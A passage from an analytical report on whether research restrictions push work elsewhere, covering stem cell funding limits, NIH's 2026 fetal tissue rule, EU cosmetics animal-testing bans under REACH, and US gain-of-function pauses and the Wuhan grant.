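The cautious version of the claim is easier to defend. Bush announced his limits in August 2001, so they cannot explain why embryonic cells had spread so slowly before then, though uncertainty about federal money may have contributed to the delay. Induced cells also had a better starting position, because hardly anyone knew how to grow human embryonic stem cells in 1998, but by 2007 many laboratories did and could apply the same culture methods to induced cells. Even Krauthammer predicted that scientists with no moral qualms would adopt the new technique because it was simple and powerful.

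The survey results suggest the same. Researchers who used only induced cells overwhelmingly said they chose them because the technology was exciting, the cells were easy to make and they might be useful in treatment. They rarely mentioned funding worries, and none mentioned policy restrictions. This is not conclusive, because people who have escaped a restriction have little reason to bring it up. Researchers who worked only with embryonic cells talked about the rules a lot. One had given up NIH funding to keep using particular lines, and another had moved to Belgium to derive new ones.

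A better test is whether embryonic stem cell research shrank as induced cells spread, as it should have if researchers were replacing one with the other. Scott and colleagues sorted the papers by which cells they used, and the following counts come from their figures.

| Papers using | 2008 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Embryonic cells only | about 279 | 413 |
| Both kinds | 3 | 100 |
| Induced cells only | 12 | 61 |
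| Total | about 294 | 574 |

Papers using embryonic cells, alone or with induced ones, rose from about 280 to 513. Some of this growth probably came from state funding and President Obama's decision to lift the limits in 2009, and embryonic stem cell research might have grown faster without an alternative. But the restricted work did not fall, so these counts do not show displacement. If researchers did substitute one method for the other, they most likely did so in the 61 papers that used only induced cells, about a tenth of the field.

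The share of induced-cell papers that also used embryonic cells rose from 3 of 15 in 2008 to 100 of 161 in 2010. (Conger gives 98 of 158 for 2010, also 62 percent.) Induced cells were giving researchers a new reason to use embryonic cells rather than freeing them from doing so.

The same scientists often worked with both induced and embryonic stem cells. Scott and colleagues looked at the last author on each paper, who is usually the head of the laboratory. Of the 69 senior authors who worked with induced cells in 2008 and 2009, 55 also used embryonic cells and only 14 used induced cells alone. Nearly half of the 69, including five of those 14, belonged to a single network of co-authors centred on Harvard and the University of Wisconsin. Scott and colleagues had expected more newcomers if the technology was opening the field to scientists who had avoided embryos.

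Scientific curiosity and experience explain much of why specialists in embryonic cells took up induced cells so quickly. Conger's report also describes researchers rushing to protect themselves against a possible loss of federal funding. Induced cells would have given them that protection, because a laboratory that can work with both kinds can keep using embryonic cells while they remain legal and funded, and switch quickly if the rules change. A restriction, or the threat of one, could therefore lead laboratories to prepare for a change of method years before it appears in the number of papers.

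Scott and colleagues went further and argued that cutting off money for embryonic stem cell research would have "disastrous consequences" for induced cells too. They wrote while the lawsuit over federal funding was in court, and their evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. It shows that many laboratories used both kinds of cell, but not how well they would have managed with one.

### A substitute that needed the original

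Scientists working with induced cells needed embryonic ones mainly for comparison. A researcher who claims that a reprogrammed skin cell behaves like an embryonic stem cell has to know how the embryonic cell behaves, and ideally grows the two side by side under the same conditions. In their 2007 paper, Thomson and his colleagues judged the new human cells by the criteria his group had originally proposed for embryonic ones. One scientist in the 2010 survey called H9, an embryonic line, "the standard" and said it was needed as a control. Another reported not having seen papers on induced cells without such a comparison.

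Researchers also expected to learn from embryonic cells how to turn induced cells into useful tissue. BioEdge's *Two-track research needed, say stem cell scientists* quotes a *Nature* editorial that made this argument within weeks of the discovery and said it was "exactly the wrong time" to constrain embryonic stem cell research.

This dependence matters more ethically if it requires more embryos. Often it did not, because the researchers who compared the two kinds of cell mostly used a few old, federally approved lines, such as H1, H7 and H9. Using these lines as a benchmark adds little harm in the view of someone who objects to destroying embryos but accepts research on existing cells, which was roughly Bush's position. Someone who regards any use of the cells as complicity would disagree.

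Restricting the use of existing embryonic stem cell lines can also lead researchers to create new ones, which means using more embryos. A researcher in New Jersey told Scott and colleagues that state funding for a project on the H9 line ended before NIH had approved the line under its new guidelines. The researcher derived a new line to submit for approval instead. NIH approved H9 after a nine-month delay.

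The need for a benchmark is also open to question, because scientists who work with embryonic cells benefit from the belief that those cells are irreplaceable. Hauskeller and Weber interviewed 24 stem cell researchers in Britain and Germany and repeatedly heard embryonic cells called the "gold standard". They argue that this description helped justify continuing the controversial work. A senior British scientist worried openly that people would say embryonic cells were no longer needed. One German interviewee doubted the phrase because embryonic lines differ from one another. He gave the example of 17 lines made at Harvard, which differed in the cell types they most readily turned into.

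The publication counts suggest that the need was real, since researchers were running the comparisons. But the counts cover only the first years of the technology. Scott and colleagues acknowledged that these years might be a vetting period, in which experienced laboratories checked a method that could later overtake the old one.

By 2026 the dependence on embryonic lines had narrowed. FASEB (2026) told NIH that existing embryonic lines were sufficient for assessing new induced ones. It wanted new embryonic lines because scientists remain unsure how to define the different states of pluripotency, and old lines may not reflect what they learn. It suggested that NIH set criteria for when a new line is necessary. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) took a stronger position and called embryonic stem cells irreplaceable.

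Nearly two decades after the discovery of induced cells, NIH still funds research on embryonic ones. NIH (2026) reports that this support has been roughly level since 2019, while its support for induced cells has risen steadily. It has approved 503 embryonic lines, the last in December 2023, and requests to add more have declined. Some of the growth in induced cells may be research that would otherwise have used embryos, but the spending trend alone doesn't show how much.

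### Fetal tissue and the promise of alternatives

On 22 January 2026, NIH stopped funding research that uses human fetal tissue from elective abortions. Ropes & Gray's *NIH Prohibits Use of Federal Funds for Research Involving Human Fetal Tissue* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes an earlier moratorium from 1988 to 1993 and restrictions imposed in 2019 and removed in 2021. Like those restrictions, the 2026 rule is a condition on funding. Tissue from miscarriages and stillbirths is still eligible, although scientists say it is often unsuitable for their studies. Associated Press' *Trump administration halts use of human fetal tissue in NIH-funded research* adds that researchers may also keep using cell lines made from fetal tissue years ago.

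NIH defended the rule mainly by arguing that better technology was available. Its director, Jay Bhattacharya, cited the spread of validated alternatives and a sustained decline in NIH-supported work with the tissue in *NIH Announces Shift Away from Human Fetal Tissue Research* (2026). The health department's statement *Research Using Human Fetal Tissue* (HHS, 2026) also gave an ethical reason, promoting the dignity of human life.

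HealthDay (2026) reports that NIH spent $115 million on research using fetal tissue in 2018 and $53 million, on 77 projects, in 2024. This decline is limited evidence that scientists no longer need the tissue, because government restrictions caused some of it. The 2019 restrictions ended such work in NIH's own laboratories and sent outside proposals to an ethics board, which recommended against funding 13 of the 14 it reviewed in 2020. But the restrictions ended in 2021, and spending three years later was still less than half the 2018 level. Researchers may have found better methods, or they may have stayed away because they expected the next administration to reverse the policy again, in which case the restrictions continued to reduce this research after their repeal.

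The new rule also makes it easier to switch methods than the 2001 limits did. Scientists with a current grant for fetal tissue research can keep the money if they spend it on permitted work within the same project. This gives them a strong reason to change methods and stay in the field, if another method can answer their question.

The Progress Educational Trust quotes NIH's claim that organoids (small tissues grown from stem cells), tissue chips and computational biology "can drive discovery while reducing ethical concerns". Organoids raise some ethical questions of their own. Tyler Lamb, policy director of the ISSCR, told Fierce Biotech (*NIH imposes full ban of aborted fetal tissue in research*) that such tools often complement fetal tissue rather than replace it. He called the tissue the gold standard for revealing how human cells and organs form. Anyone growing an organoid to imitate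 a developing organ needs to know what that organ is like. Lamb's society represents the affected researchers, and the scientists who defended embryonic cells in 2008 were also defending their own work, but his scientific point is similar to theirs.

The benchmark may be harder to preserve in this case. An embryonic stem cell line can supply laboratories for decades, so Bush's policy could exclude new lines and still leave a standard for comparison. Fresh fetal tissue does not renew itself this way. Published measurements and old cell lines will be enough for some comparisons, and researchers with private or foreign funding can make others. An NIH-funded laboratory may have no adequate way to check its organoids on questions that nobody has yet studied in fetal tissue.

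After the announcement, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. directed the rest of his department to follow the same rule. NIH's consultation on replacing embryonic stem cells closed on 24 April 2026, and the agency is not publicly known to have decided since. It also did not answer Fierce Biotech's question about which research models it would fund in place of fetal tissue. Without later grant figures, nobody can tell whether the affected scientists have switched to organoids, found other funders or dropped their research questions.

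## Did cosmetics bans stop animal tests or shift them abroad and into chemicals law?

Animal tests on cosmetics ingredients became much rarer after the European Union banned them, but they did not end. Most of the later tests that researchers have traced were run by companies to comply with the EU's chemicals law, which covers the same ingredients and can still require animal data. Nobody knows how many tests moved to other countries, because the EU's statistics cover only tests done within the EU.

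### A ban on tests and a ban on sales

The EU's ban on testing finished cosmetics on animals took effect on 11 September 2004, and its ban on testing their ingredients on animals followed on 11 March 2009, according to the European Commission. A ban on selling animal-tested cosmetics also began in March 2009, with exceptions for three kinds of test that were especially hard to replace: repeated-dose toxicity (the effects of taking a substance for weeks or months), reproductive toxicity, and toxicokinetics (how the body absorbs, changes and gets rid of a substance). The sales ban covered these too from 11 March 2013.

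In September 2011 the Commission reported that non-animal methods for these effects would not be ready in time. It could have proposed new legislation, but it kept the 2013 date.

The testing ban binds only laboratories inside the EU. The sales ban stops companies from getting around it by testing an ingredient abroad and then selling the finished product in the EU. Between 2009 and 2013, however, companies could still sell products in the EU that relied on new foreign tests for the three excepted effects.

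Members of the European Federation for Cosmetic Ingredients had tested ingredients on animals outside the EU so that they could sell them in China and Japan. The federation asked whether products containing those ingredients could also be sold in Europe. In September 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that the sales ban applies if a company relies on the test results to show that a product is safe for the EU market, wherever the tests were done and even if foreign law required them.

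The ruling still allows a company to test an ingredient on animals because China requires it and sell the same ingredient in Europe, as long as the European safety assessment relies on other evidence. A marketing ban therefore does little to prevent tests that a foreign government requires for its own market.

### China's requirements

China mattered most here because it is one of the two largest cosmetics markets and long required animal tests on imported products. The United States, the other of the two, generally allows such tests but does not require them.

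China has since relaxed its rules. In 2014 it dropped the animal-testing requirement for ordinary cosmetics made in China, such as shampoo and make-up. In May 2021 it extended the exemption to many ordinary imports if the manufacturer supplied a safety assessment and an official certificate of good manufacturing practice. Knight, Rovida and colleagues (2021), in *Continuing Animal Tests on Cosmetic Ingredients for REACH in the EU*, report that China still required animal tests for new ingredients and for "special" cosmetics, such as hair dyes and sunscreens. They also describe a 2021 Chinese rule that let companies prove most advertising claims with human trials instead of animal tests, although China requires animal tests before a human trial can begin.

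Tests for the Chinese market are a poor measure of displacement. China would have required them even without the EU bans, so a European company that tested a lipstick for sale in Shanghai had usually not moved a test out of Europe. Showing displacement would require evidence that the bans led companies to run more tests in China than they would have run anyway.

No such count exists for China or any other country. The Commission's statistics on laboratory animals cover only the EU and omit life stages that EU laboratory animal law does not protect. It is plausible that particular companies simply moved their cosmetics testing abroad, but nobody has measured whether the industry as a whole did.

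### Why chemicals law can require a banned test

The EU adopted its chemicals law, REACH, in 2006. A company that makes or imports more than one tonne of a chemical a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and submit a dossier on its hazards. The dossier must include more information as the quantity rises. For example, a study of development before birth is a standard requirement only above 100 tonnes a year.

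Under REACH, animal testing is a last resort. Companies can instead use tests on cells or tissue, computer predictions, or results from a similar chemical (read-across). But ECHA can reject this evidence and ask for a new animal test. A company that fails to satisfy ECHA may lose its registration and the right to sell the substance.

REACH does not automatically exempt cosmetics ingredients. According to ECHA's *Cosmetics Regulation and REACH*, the cosmetics law forbids animal tests only when companies carry them out to meet that law's own requirements, which protect consumers. REACH also protects workers, who may handle an ingredient more often, in larger quantities and at higher concentrations than consumers do. ECHA therefore considers that the cosmetics ban does not prevent animal tests for workers' safety, for the environment or for an ingredient's other uses.

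These exceptions cover a large part of the industry. Most cosmetics ingredients have other uses, for example in medicines, food or cleaning products. Even for ingredients used only in cosmetics, 86 percent of the dossiers that Knight and colleagues examined report a production stage at which workers might be exposed.

A company can't use a new REACH test to prove that a cosmetic is safe for consumers, but ECHA notes that the cosmetic may be banned if the test shows that it is unsafe.

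### Counting the tests that remained

Knight and colleagues tried to find out how much animal testing continued under REACH. In December 2020 they searched ECHA's public database and found 3,206 dossiers that listed cosmetics as a use. Removing every substance with another declared use, or signs of one, left 419 dossiers. Of these, 63 contained animal tests for human health effects completed after the cosmetics ban. The cut-off was March 2009 for tests of irritation, genetic damage and the effects of a single dose, and March 2013 for tests of other effects.

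The 63 dossiers contained 104 such tests. Knight and colleagues attribute 88 of them to REACH and 16 to other purposes, such as medical devices or foreign rules. Companies directly confirmed the purpose of only 22 of the 88. For most of the rest, Knight and colleagues infer the purpose from statements in the dossiers, dates close to REACH registration deadlines, and how the companies went about testing. The inference is reasonable, but some of these tests may have served another purpose.

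The 63 dossiers are best read as a minimum for ingredients with a declared cosmetics use that companies tested on animals after the ban. They make up 15 percent of the 419, but that share is not an estimate for the whole industry. The study leaves out more than 2,700 dossiers for ingredients with several uses. Some of those ingredients probably also went through new animal tests, though it would be hard to say which tests were for cosmetics. The database also excludes chemicals that companies make or import in quantities below one tonne a year.

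The dossiers also show a steep decline in animal testing. They record 2,180 animal tests, about 88 percent of which date from before 2009. Companies ran most of these older tests between 1975 and 2008. If the older tests were spread evenly over those years, they would average a little over 50 a year, compared with about 20 a year from 2009 to 2020. The size of the decline depended on what the tests were for.

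| Effect tested | Change in animal tests after 2009 | Animal tests after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Skin and eye irritation | about −90% | 17 |
| Genetic damage | about −90% | 2 |
| Harm from a single dose | −51% | 48 |
| Harm from repeated doses | −51% | 9 |
| Harm to development before birth | −60% | 3 |
| Harm to reproduction | +4% | 8 |

The other 17 tests after the ban comprised 16 for skin allergy and one on how the body processes a substance.

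Animal tests fell most where regulators had accepted other methods. If the cosmetics ban had caused the whole decline, tests for reproductive harm should have fallen too, because the ban applied whether or not a replacement existed. REACH, the EU's chemicals law, probably explains much of the difference, since it still required information that companies could get only from animal tests.

The ban may also account for less of the decline than the dates suggest. REACH requires companies to submit every earlier study they can find, so the database contains decades of old tests. Once a substance has an adequate test on record, nobody needs to repeat it, so some decline would have occurred without a ban. Over the same years, however, REACH also created new demands for data, which encouraged more testing. Comparing cosmetics ingredients with similar chemicals that have no use in cosmetics would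 help to separate these effects, but Knight and colleagues do not do this.

Their figures allow a rough check on the period when the sales ban was incomplete. For the effects they assign to the 2013 deadline, they count 81 tests from 2009 to March 2013 and 37 in the nearly eight years that followed. Companies may have stopped testing when they could no longer use the results to sell cosmetics. But REACH requires more of these tests for large-volume chemicals, which had registration deadlines in 2010 and 2013, so the number of tests would probably have fallen after 2013 anyway.

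Knight and colleagues also checked whether foreign rules could explain the tests after the ban. The purpose of testing was unclear for 42 of the 63 substances. Sixteen of these were already on China's list of permitted ingredients when companies tested them, so they needed no new test for import. For 18 others, the laboratory animals came from suppliers outside China, so the tests were unlikely to be for the Chinese authorities. They calculate that 27 of the 104 tests had a greater or unknown chance of being for a non-EU country. Since REACH dossiers concern individual chemicals, this check would miss animal tests on finished products, which China also required for imports.

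Official statistics do not identify most of this testing as cosmetics testing. The EU's 2020 report on laboratory animals recorded no tests under the cosmetics law because it counted every REACH test under industrial chemicals. A reader relying on that report would wrongly conclude that cosmetics testing in the EU had ended.

### The Symrise cases

The conflict between the two laws reached the courts in a case brought by Symrise, a German supplier of fragrances and chemicals. In March 2018 ECHA told the company to test two ultraviolet filters used only in cosmetics, homosalate and 2-ethylhexyl salicylate, on animals. The studies required for 2-ethylhexyl salicylate included a test of development before birth in rats or rabbits, a reproduction study that follows rats and their offspring, and a study of sexual development in fish (*Symrise v ECHA*, EU General Court, 2023). ECHA rejected the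 substitute evidence Symrise had offered.

Symrise argued that REACH applies "without prejudice" to the cosmetics law's ban on animal testing, and could require environmental tests on the filter but no new animal tests for human health. It also disputed the concern about workers. People put sunscreen on their skin repeatedly and without protective equipment, while factories try to prevent contact. An EU scientific committee had already assessed the filter for consumers, and Symrise thought this settled the question of workers' safety too. Unilever, which supported Symrise in court, submitted an assessment of its factory in Buxtehude, Germany, to show that workers faced no significant exposure.

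The exposure argument is persuasive for a sunscreen ingredient, at least in a well-run factory, but it is weaker as a general rule because workers may handle some ingredients in a concentrated form that consumers never touch. But if possible contact at work is enough to justify a test, a ban on testing cosmetics ingredients protects animals only when a company can satisfy REACH without animal tests. The animal rights group PETA told the court that allowing such tests would let a company claim it had not tested a cosmetic on animals even though an ingredient had been through a full set of REACH tests.

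ECHA's Board of Appeal dismissed Symrise's challenge in August 2020 (ECHA, *Board of Appeal decisions concerning vertebrate animal testing on cosmetic ingredients*, 2020). The General Court also ruled against Symrise on 22 November 2023. It rejected the argument that the cosmetics ban takes precedence over REACH, according to C&EN's *European court rejects Symrise bid to avoid animal tests*. Cruelty Free Europe, a campaign group that had supported Symrise, tried to appeal in both cases, but on 28 May 2024 the Court of Justice refused to hear either appeal (Official Journal of the European Union, *Sprawa C-78/24 P* and *Sprawa C-79/24 P*, 2024).

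*European Court decision renders ban on animal testing for cosmetics meaningless*, a campaigners' article in PoliticsHome, estimates that the tests on the two filters would involve more than 5,500 animals. It also claims that the British government used ECHA's decision to justify abandoning its own 1998 ban. If so, the European interpretation also weakened a restriction that the EU didn't control.

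Unusually, the regulated companies wanted the restriction to be stricter. WWD's *Animal Cosmetics Testing at Issue Again in the EU*, a report in a fashion trade newspaper, describes a joint statement by Humane Society International and companies including L'Oréal, Procter & Gamble and Unilever, which opposed ECHA's demands and asked for a way to assess workers' safety without animals. The companies had commercial reasons for this position, since they would avoid the cost of the tests and could keep promising customers that they did not test on animals. Even so, testing moved into chemicals law because a regulator with a different duty ordered it, not because companies were looking for a loophole, and at least one company spent years trying to avoid the tests.

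### What the Commission plans to change

The Commission could have tried to settle the conflict through legislation, but CosmeticOBS, a cosmetics industry news site, reports that the Commission postponed any review of how the two laws fit together until the Symrise judgments. Meanwhile, more than 1.2 million people signed a European citizens' initiative that called for stronger protection of the cosmetics ban and an end to animal testing. In 2023 the Commission responded by promising a plan to phase out animal tests for chemical safety.

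The European Commission confirmed in its July 2025 chemicals industry plan that it would publish a roadmap, and the *Roadmap towards phasing out animal testing for chemical safety assessments* (2026) followed in June. It contains 22 actions and more than 30 recommendations for particular kinds of test, but sets no date for ending animal testing. The Commission intends to adopt or propose the legal changes needed for its short-term measures by the end of 2029.

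None of the 22 actions exempts cosmetics ingredients from REACH tests. The Commission will ask ECHA and its committee of member states to do more to ensure they accept animal tests only as a last resort, but REACH already contains that principle. Symrise and ECHA disagreed about when the last resort had been reached.

Some of the technical measures may matter more for cosmetics. The roadmap proposes replacing tests for the effects of a single swallowed dose with computer models in the short term. These tests made up 41 of the 104 animal tests that Knight and colleagues found after the ban, more than any other type. Replacements for reproductive toxicity tests, which were at issue in the Symrise cases, are further off, because the Commission first wants to develop a set of cell tests and computer models that can reliably separate harmful substances from harmless ones.

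### Did the bans produce better methods?

Supporters of strict bans often argue that a firm deadline forces industry to invent replacements for animal tests, and the cosmetics case partly supports them. The Commission reports that the EU has provided close to €1.5 billion over the past two decades for research related to alternatives to animal testing. It also worked with the cosmetics industry on a research project called SEURAT. WWD reports that beauty companies now often test products on lab-grown skin.

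The spending does not show that the cosmetics bans produced the methods, because it also supports work relevant to chemicals, medicines and pesticides, and REACH gave companies in many industries a reason to want cheaper tests. The bans probably made cosmetics companies more eager to develop alternatives, but no study estimates how much of the investment would have happened without the bans.

There is better evidence that new methods replaced animal tests once they existed. After an international body approved cell and tissue tests for irritation, the EU in 2016 amended REACH, the law under which animal testing had continued, to make companies use them unless this was technically impossible. Knight and colleagues found no animal tests for skin or eye irritation on cosmetics-only ingredients after June of that year. The amendment therefore closed the gap in the cosmetics ban for irritation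 tests. The substitution was benign because researchers were answering much the same safety question without using an animal.

A similar change for skin allergy was less successful. Nine of the 15 allergy tests that Knight and colleagues attribute to REACH came after the new requirement took effect in October 2016. Some ingredients did not dissolve well enough in water for the cell tests. In other cases, the alternative methods suggested that a substance caused allergies, and the company then had to use mice to determine how strongly, because regulators required that information too.

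Companies could also have avoided some animal tests with methods they already had. Of 36 substances they tested under REACH for harm from a single swallowed dose, only five received a hazard classification for it. Under ECHA's guidance, a cell test combined with a computer prediction would probably have been enough for most of the others. Knight and colleagues do not know why companies didn't try this. Companies may have been cautious because a rejected dossier can endanger their registration.

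The 2013 deadline did not produce full replacements for repeated-dose and reproductive tests, which the Commission still describes as highly challenging to replace thirteen years later. One of the main substitutes, read-across, predicts a chemical's effects from good data on a similar chemical, and those data have usually come from animals. Read-across accounted for between 34 and 39 percent of the evidence types recorded in the cosmetics dossiers for repeated oral doses, reproduction and development. Companies can keep using old results without harming more animals, but the method works less well for an ingredient unlike any that already has data.

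### How much testing ended, moved or changed category

Whether the 88 REACH tests count as displacement depends on what companies would have done without the cosmetics ban. Some would have tested an ingredient for consumer safety and used the same result in their REACH dossier. In those cases the ban changed only the legal reason for the test, which is reclassification. In other cases, REACH would have required a test that the cosmetics assessment would not have needed, so the ban neither prevented nor displaced it. The outcome for the animals was the same either way, and the dossiers don't show which tests belong to which group. Reclassification could therefore account for at most 88 tests among the cosmetics-only ingredients in the study.

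That is a small number for about twelve years, given that companies had earlier run a little over 50 tests a year on these ingredients. Most of the testing seems to have ended because of the bans, new methods and the use of existing data together, though it is uncertain how much the bans contributed. Companies may also have avoided tests by developing fewer new ingredients, which dossiers for registered chemicals would not show.

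The number of tests may understate how many animals are used, however, because the remaining tests may be the largest. A study that breeds rats and examines their offspring uses far more animals than a test of a single dose. By March 2021 ECHA had requested at least 20 more repeated-dose, developmental and reproductive studies on cosmetics-only ingredients, and companies had not yet submitted the results. ECHA was also still reviewing dossiers for larger-volume chemicals. About 85 percent of the cosmetics-only dossiers were in a later group that it planned to review by 2027, so testing under chemicals law could grow.

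No one has measured whether cosmetics bans moved animal tests abroad. The European Commission plans to publish its first report on animal tests outside the EU by 2028, but the report will cover only tests that companies use to comply with EU law. It would omit tests that a European company runs abroad solely to sell cosmetics in another country.

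## Did pauses on dangerous pathogen research send it to other countries?

Nobody has shown that the American pauses on dangerous pathogen research increased such work in other countries. After the US government stopped funding some of it in October 2014, NIH exempted nearly half the affected projects, and at least two leading laboratories waited for the pause to end. The American grant that supported coronavirus research in Wuhan during the pause began before it, and officials let the grant continue because they judged that the pause did not cover it. The grant therefore does not prove that the work moved to China, although some people cite it as proof.

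The pauses concern gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. Much of this is harmless work, such as altering a bacterium so that it makes a drug. The dispute is over experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful or help it spread. Supporters say these experiments can reveal which viruses might cause a pandemic and help scientists prepare vaccines. Opponents fear that an accident or deliberate misuse could start a pandemic.

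### A voluntary pause and a funding pause

In late 2011 it became known that two NIH-funded groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between mammals. On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on such work while governments and scientists discussed the risks.

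The voluntary pause lasted a year and applied only to those who signed it. The signatories came from several countries and had committed personally, so none of them could avoid the pause by moving a project abroad.

When the researchers ended the pause in January 2013, they said work could resume in countries that had settled the conditions for it, but not yet in the United States or elsewhere with American funding. Laboratories abroad with other funding could start earlier. However, the US health department published its own funding criteria about a month later, and few scientists would move a high-security laboratory to start a month sooner.

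The second pause came from the government. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories had accidents involving anthrax and bird flu, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. On 17 October the White House halted new funding for research that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air between mammals. It also asked researchers who already had funding, public or private, to stop voluntarily.

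Francis Collins, then NIH's director, told the *New York Times* in December 2017 that the pause had stopped 21 projects. NIH later made exceptions for ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. That left eleven projects that might have moved abroad.

NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for research likely to create or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. *Science* reported in 2019 that the department had approved influenza projects, on hold since 2014, in Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories.

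### Testing the claim that work moved abroad

Kawaoka and Fouchier were unusually well placed to continue outside the United States, since Kawaoka also had a laboratory at the University of Tokyo and Fouchier already worked in the Netherlands. But the pause applied to American funding wherever researchers spent it, so Fouchier's NIH-funded work stopped. His main obstacle was funding rather than location, as it had been for American stem cell researchers after 2001.

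Both scientists eventually brought their projects back for American approval, which suggests they had waited. They may have done related work with other money in the meantime. Nobody has published an account of what happened to all eleven projects.

The main attempt to map this research worldwide is *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape*, published in 2023 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Caroline Schuerger and colleagues used machine learning and expert review to find papers on pathogens that had gained or lost a function. They found that such research takes place in many countries, with the United States a leading producer, and that scientists often study gains and losses of function together, which makes it hard to isolate the disputed work.

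The map is weak evidence against a large move of research abroad, because it shows that the United States was still a major centre of the field years after the pause. It cannot show whether the American share fell after 2014, since it does not compare the years before and after. It also covers far more research than the pause did, so eleven projects could have moved abroad without visibly changing it.

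No known study measures whether this research moved to other countries after 2014. A count of papers could use influenza studies that do not enhance a virus as a comparison group, but so few projects were paused that interviews with the scientists who ran them would probably reveal more.

Growth in Chinese virology after 2014 would not be enough to show that the American pause moved research there. China had been investing in the field since the SARS outbreak of 2003, and in 2004 it agreed with France to build a maximum-security laboratory in Wuhan. Much of what followed would probably have happened without the pause.

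### US-funded coronavirus research in Wuhan

The project through which NIH funded the Wuhan Institute of Virology began in June 2014, more than four months before the pause. This timing does not fit well with the common account of the Wuhan case as an example of relocation, in which American officials paid a Chinese laboratory to do risky research they could no longer fund at home. NIH's infectious disease institute awarded the grant, for research on bat coronaviruses, to EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit organisation in New York. EcoHealth passed roughly $600,000 of the money to the Wuhan institute over five years. The two organisations had worked together before, and a paper they published in *Nature* in 2013 acknowledges support from NIH and the US Agency for International Development.

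A grant that began before the pause could still have taken on work the pause displaced. In 2016 NIH staff asked EcoHealth whether some of its planned experiments fell under the restriction. EcoHealth argued that they did not, and NIH agreed that July because nobody could reasonably expect the experiments to make the viruses more dangerous to people. NIH did require EcoHealth to stop and report if a modified virus grew much better than the original.

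In October 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the data in 2018. NIH called the result unexpected and said the research had never met the definition of work requiring special review.

Part of the dispute is over the definition of "gain-of-function research." Anthony Fauci, who headed the institute that awarded the grant, told the Senate in May 2021 that NIH had never funded such research at the Wuhan institute. Three years later Lawrence Tabak, NIH's principal deputy director, told a House committee that the answer depended on the definition. Under the broad, generic one, he said, "yes, we did." Fauci was using the narrower definition in the government's rules, so both statements can be true of the same experiments.

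Critics such as Richard Ebright, a chemical biologist at Rutgers University, say the work met the narrow definition too and NIH should have stopped it. The pause applied to what researchers could "reasonably" anticipate, so officials had to predict how an altered virus would behave. A surprising result raises doubts about a rule that relied so heavily on prediction, though it does not prove that the prediction was unreasonable.

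Even if the critics are right that NIH wrongly left restricted work outside the rule, the case does not show that the pause moved research abroad, because NIH could have made the same mistake about a laboratory in the United States. It did allow some coronavirus research to continue there. In a 2015 *Nature Medicine* paper, scientists at the University of North Carolina and colleagues, including one from Wuhan, reported that their experiments began before the pause and that NIH then approved them for continued study.

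The classification of this grant does not show how the COVID-19 pandemic began. NIH has said that the viruses studied under the grant could not have become the virus that causes COVID-19 because they were genetically too distant from it. NIH's statement covers only the viruses that the grant's researchers reported, so it neither rules out a laboratory accident involving other work nor provides evidence of one.

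The grant does show that an American funder may learn little about a foreign laboratory. NIH asked for the Wuhan institute's laboratory records and did not receive them. In 2023 the health department barred the institute from federal funding for ten years, and in January 2025 it barred EcoHealth for five years.

### What earlier security rules did

Better measurements exist for an earlier set of American rules. After the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001, Congress tightened control of "select agents", pathogens and toxins that the government lists because of the threat they pose. Laboratories had to register and secure their stocks, and staff needed security clearance. The laws also barred certain people, including citizens of some countries, from handling the agents.

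In a 2010 study, Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined papers on the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus from before and after the laws, with *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium not on the list, as a comparison. The numbers of papers and authors both rose after 2002, though they should have fallen if the rules had driven scientists away. More newcomers entered the field, and research did not become concentrated in a few institutions.

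International collaboration changed less uniformly. American scientists wrote more papers with foreign colleagues on Ebola, but fewer on anthrax research that did not require live, virulent bacteria. The decline is surprising because the controls on dangerous stocks affected that part of anthrax research the least. Some American groups may have become wary of foreign partners even where the law did not require it.

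The study also found drawbacks. Authors entered and left select agent research at a higher rate than before, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*. The number of papers per million dollars of research funding fell to between a half and a fifth of its earlier level. Security requirements probably explain some of this, but Congress was also putting large sums into biodefence, and a field that grows so quickly has to build laboratories and train people before it publishes much.

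That money makes the study hard to apply to the 2014 pause. The security laws made research slower and more expensive, but the government also paid for more of it, whereas the pause took money away. Dias and colleagues also looked for damage to American research, not growth abroad. Still, their results count against the assumption that stricter rules alone make scientists leave, at least when the government is willing to cover the cost.

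### From lists of pathogens to outcomes

Select agent rules apply to named organisms. The government's 2012 and 2014 policies on dual-use research, meaning research that could be used for harm as well as good, also covered a list of 15 agents. The 2014 funding pause was limited to three kinds of virus. A list is easy to follow, but it lets a researcher do a similar experiment with a pathogen that is not on it.

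In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that combined a longer list with a separate category for research that might make a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to replace the policy. In the order he accused the previous administration of approving life science research in China and other countries where the United States had little oversight.

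NIH's *Implementation Update* of 7 May 2025 already described the research by its outcomes, such as making an agent easier to spread, rather than by pathogen. NIH's *Implementation Update* of June 2025 explained how the agency would terminate or suspend the affected work. Officials took more than fourteen months to finish the replacement policy, which is dated 20 July 2026 and became public on 28 July.

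*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". To fall under the ban, research must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, which include making an agent more harmful, changing which hosts it can infect, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct agent. It must also be capable of causing serious harm to society, for example through an uncontrolled outbreak or large agricultural losses. The policy covers mirror organisms too, which are hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image molecules.

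Researchers can no longer avoid the rule by switching to an unlisted pathogen. The word "achieve" also means that an experiment can now fall under the ban even if nobody expected the result, which closes a gap that caused trouble in the Wuhan case. If research may meet the definition at any stage, the lead scientist must stop immediately and inform the funding agency within 24 hours.

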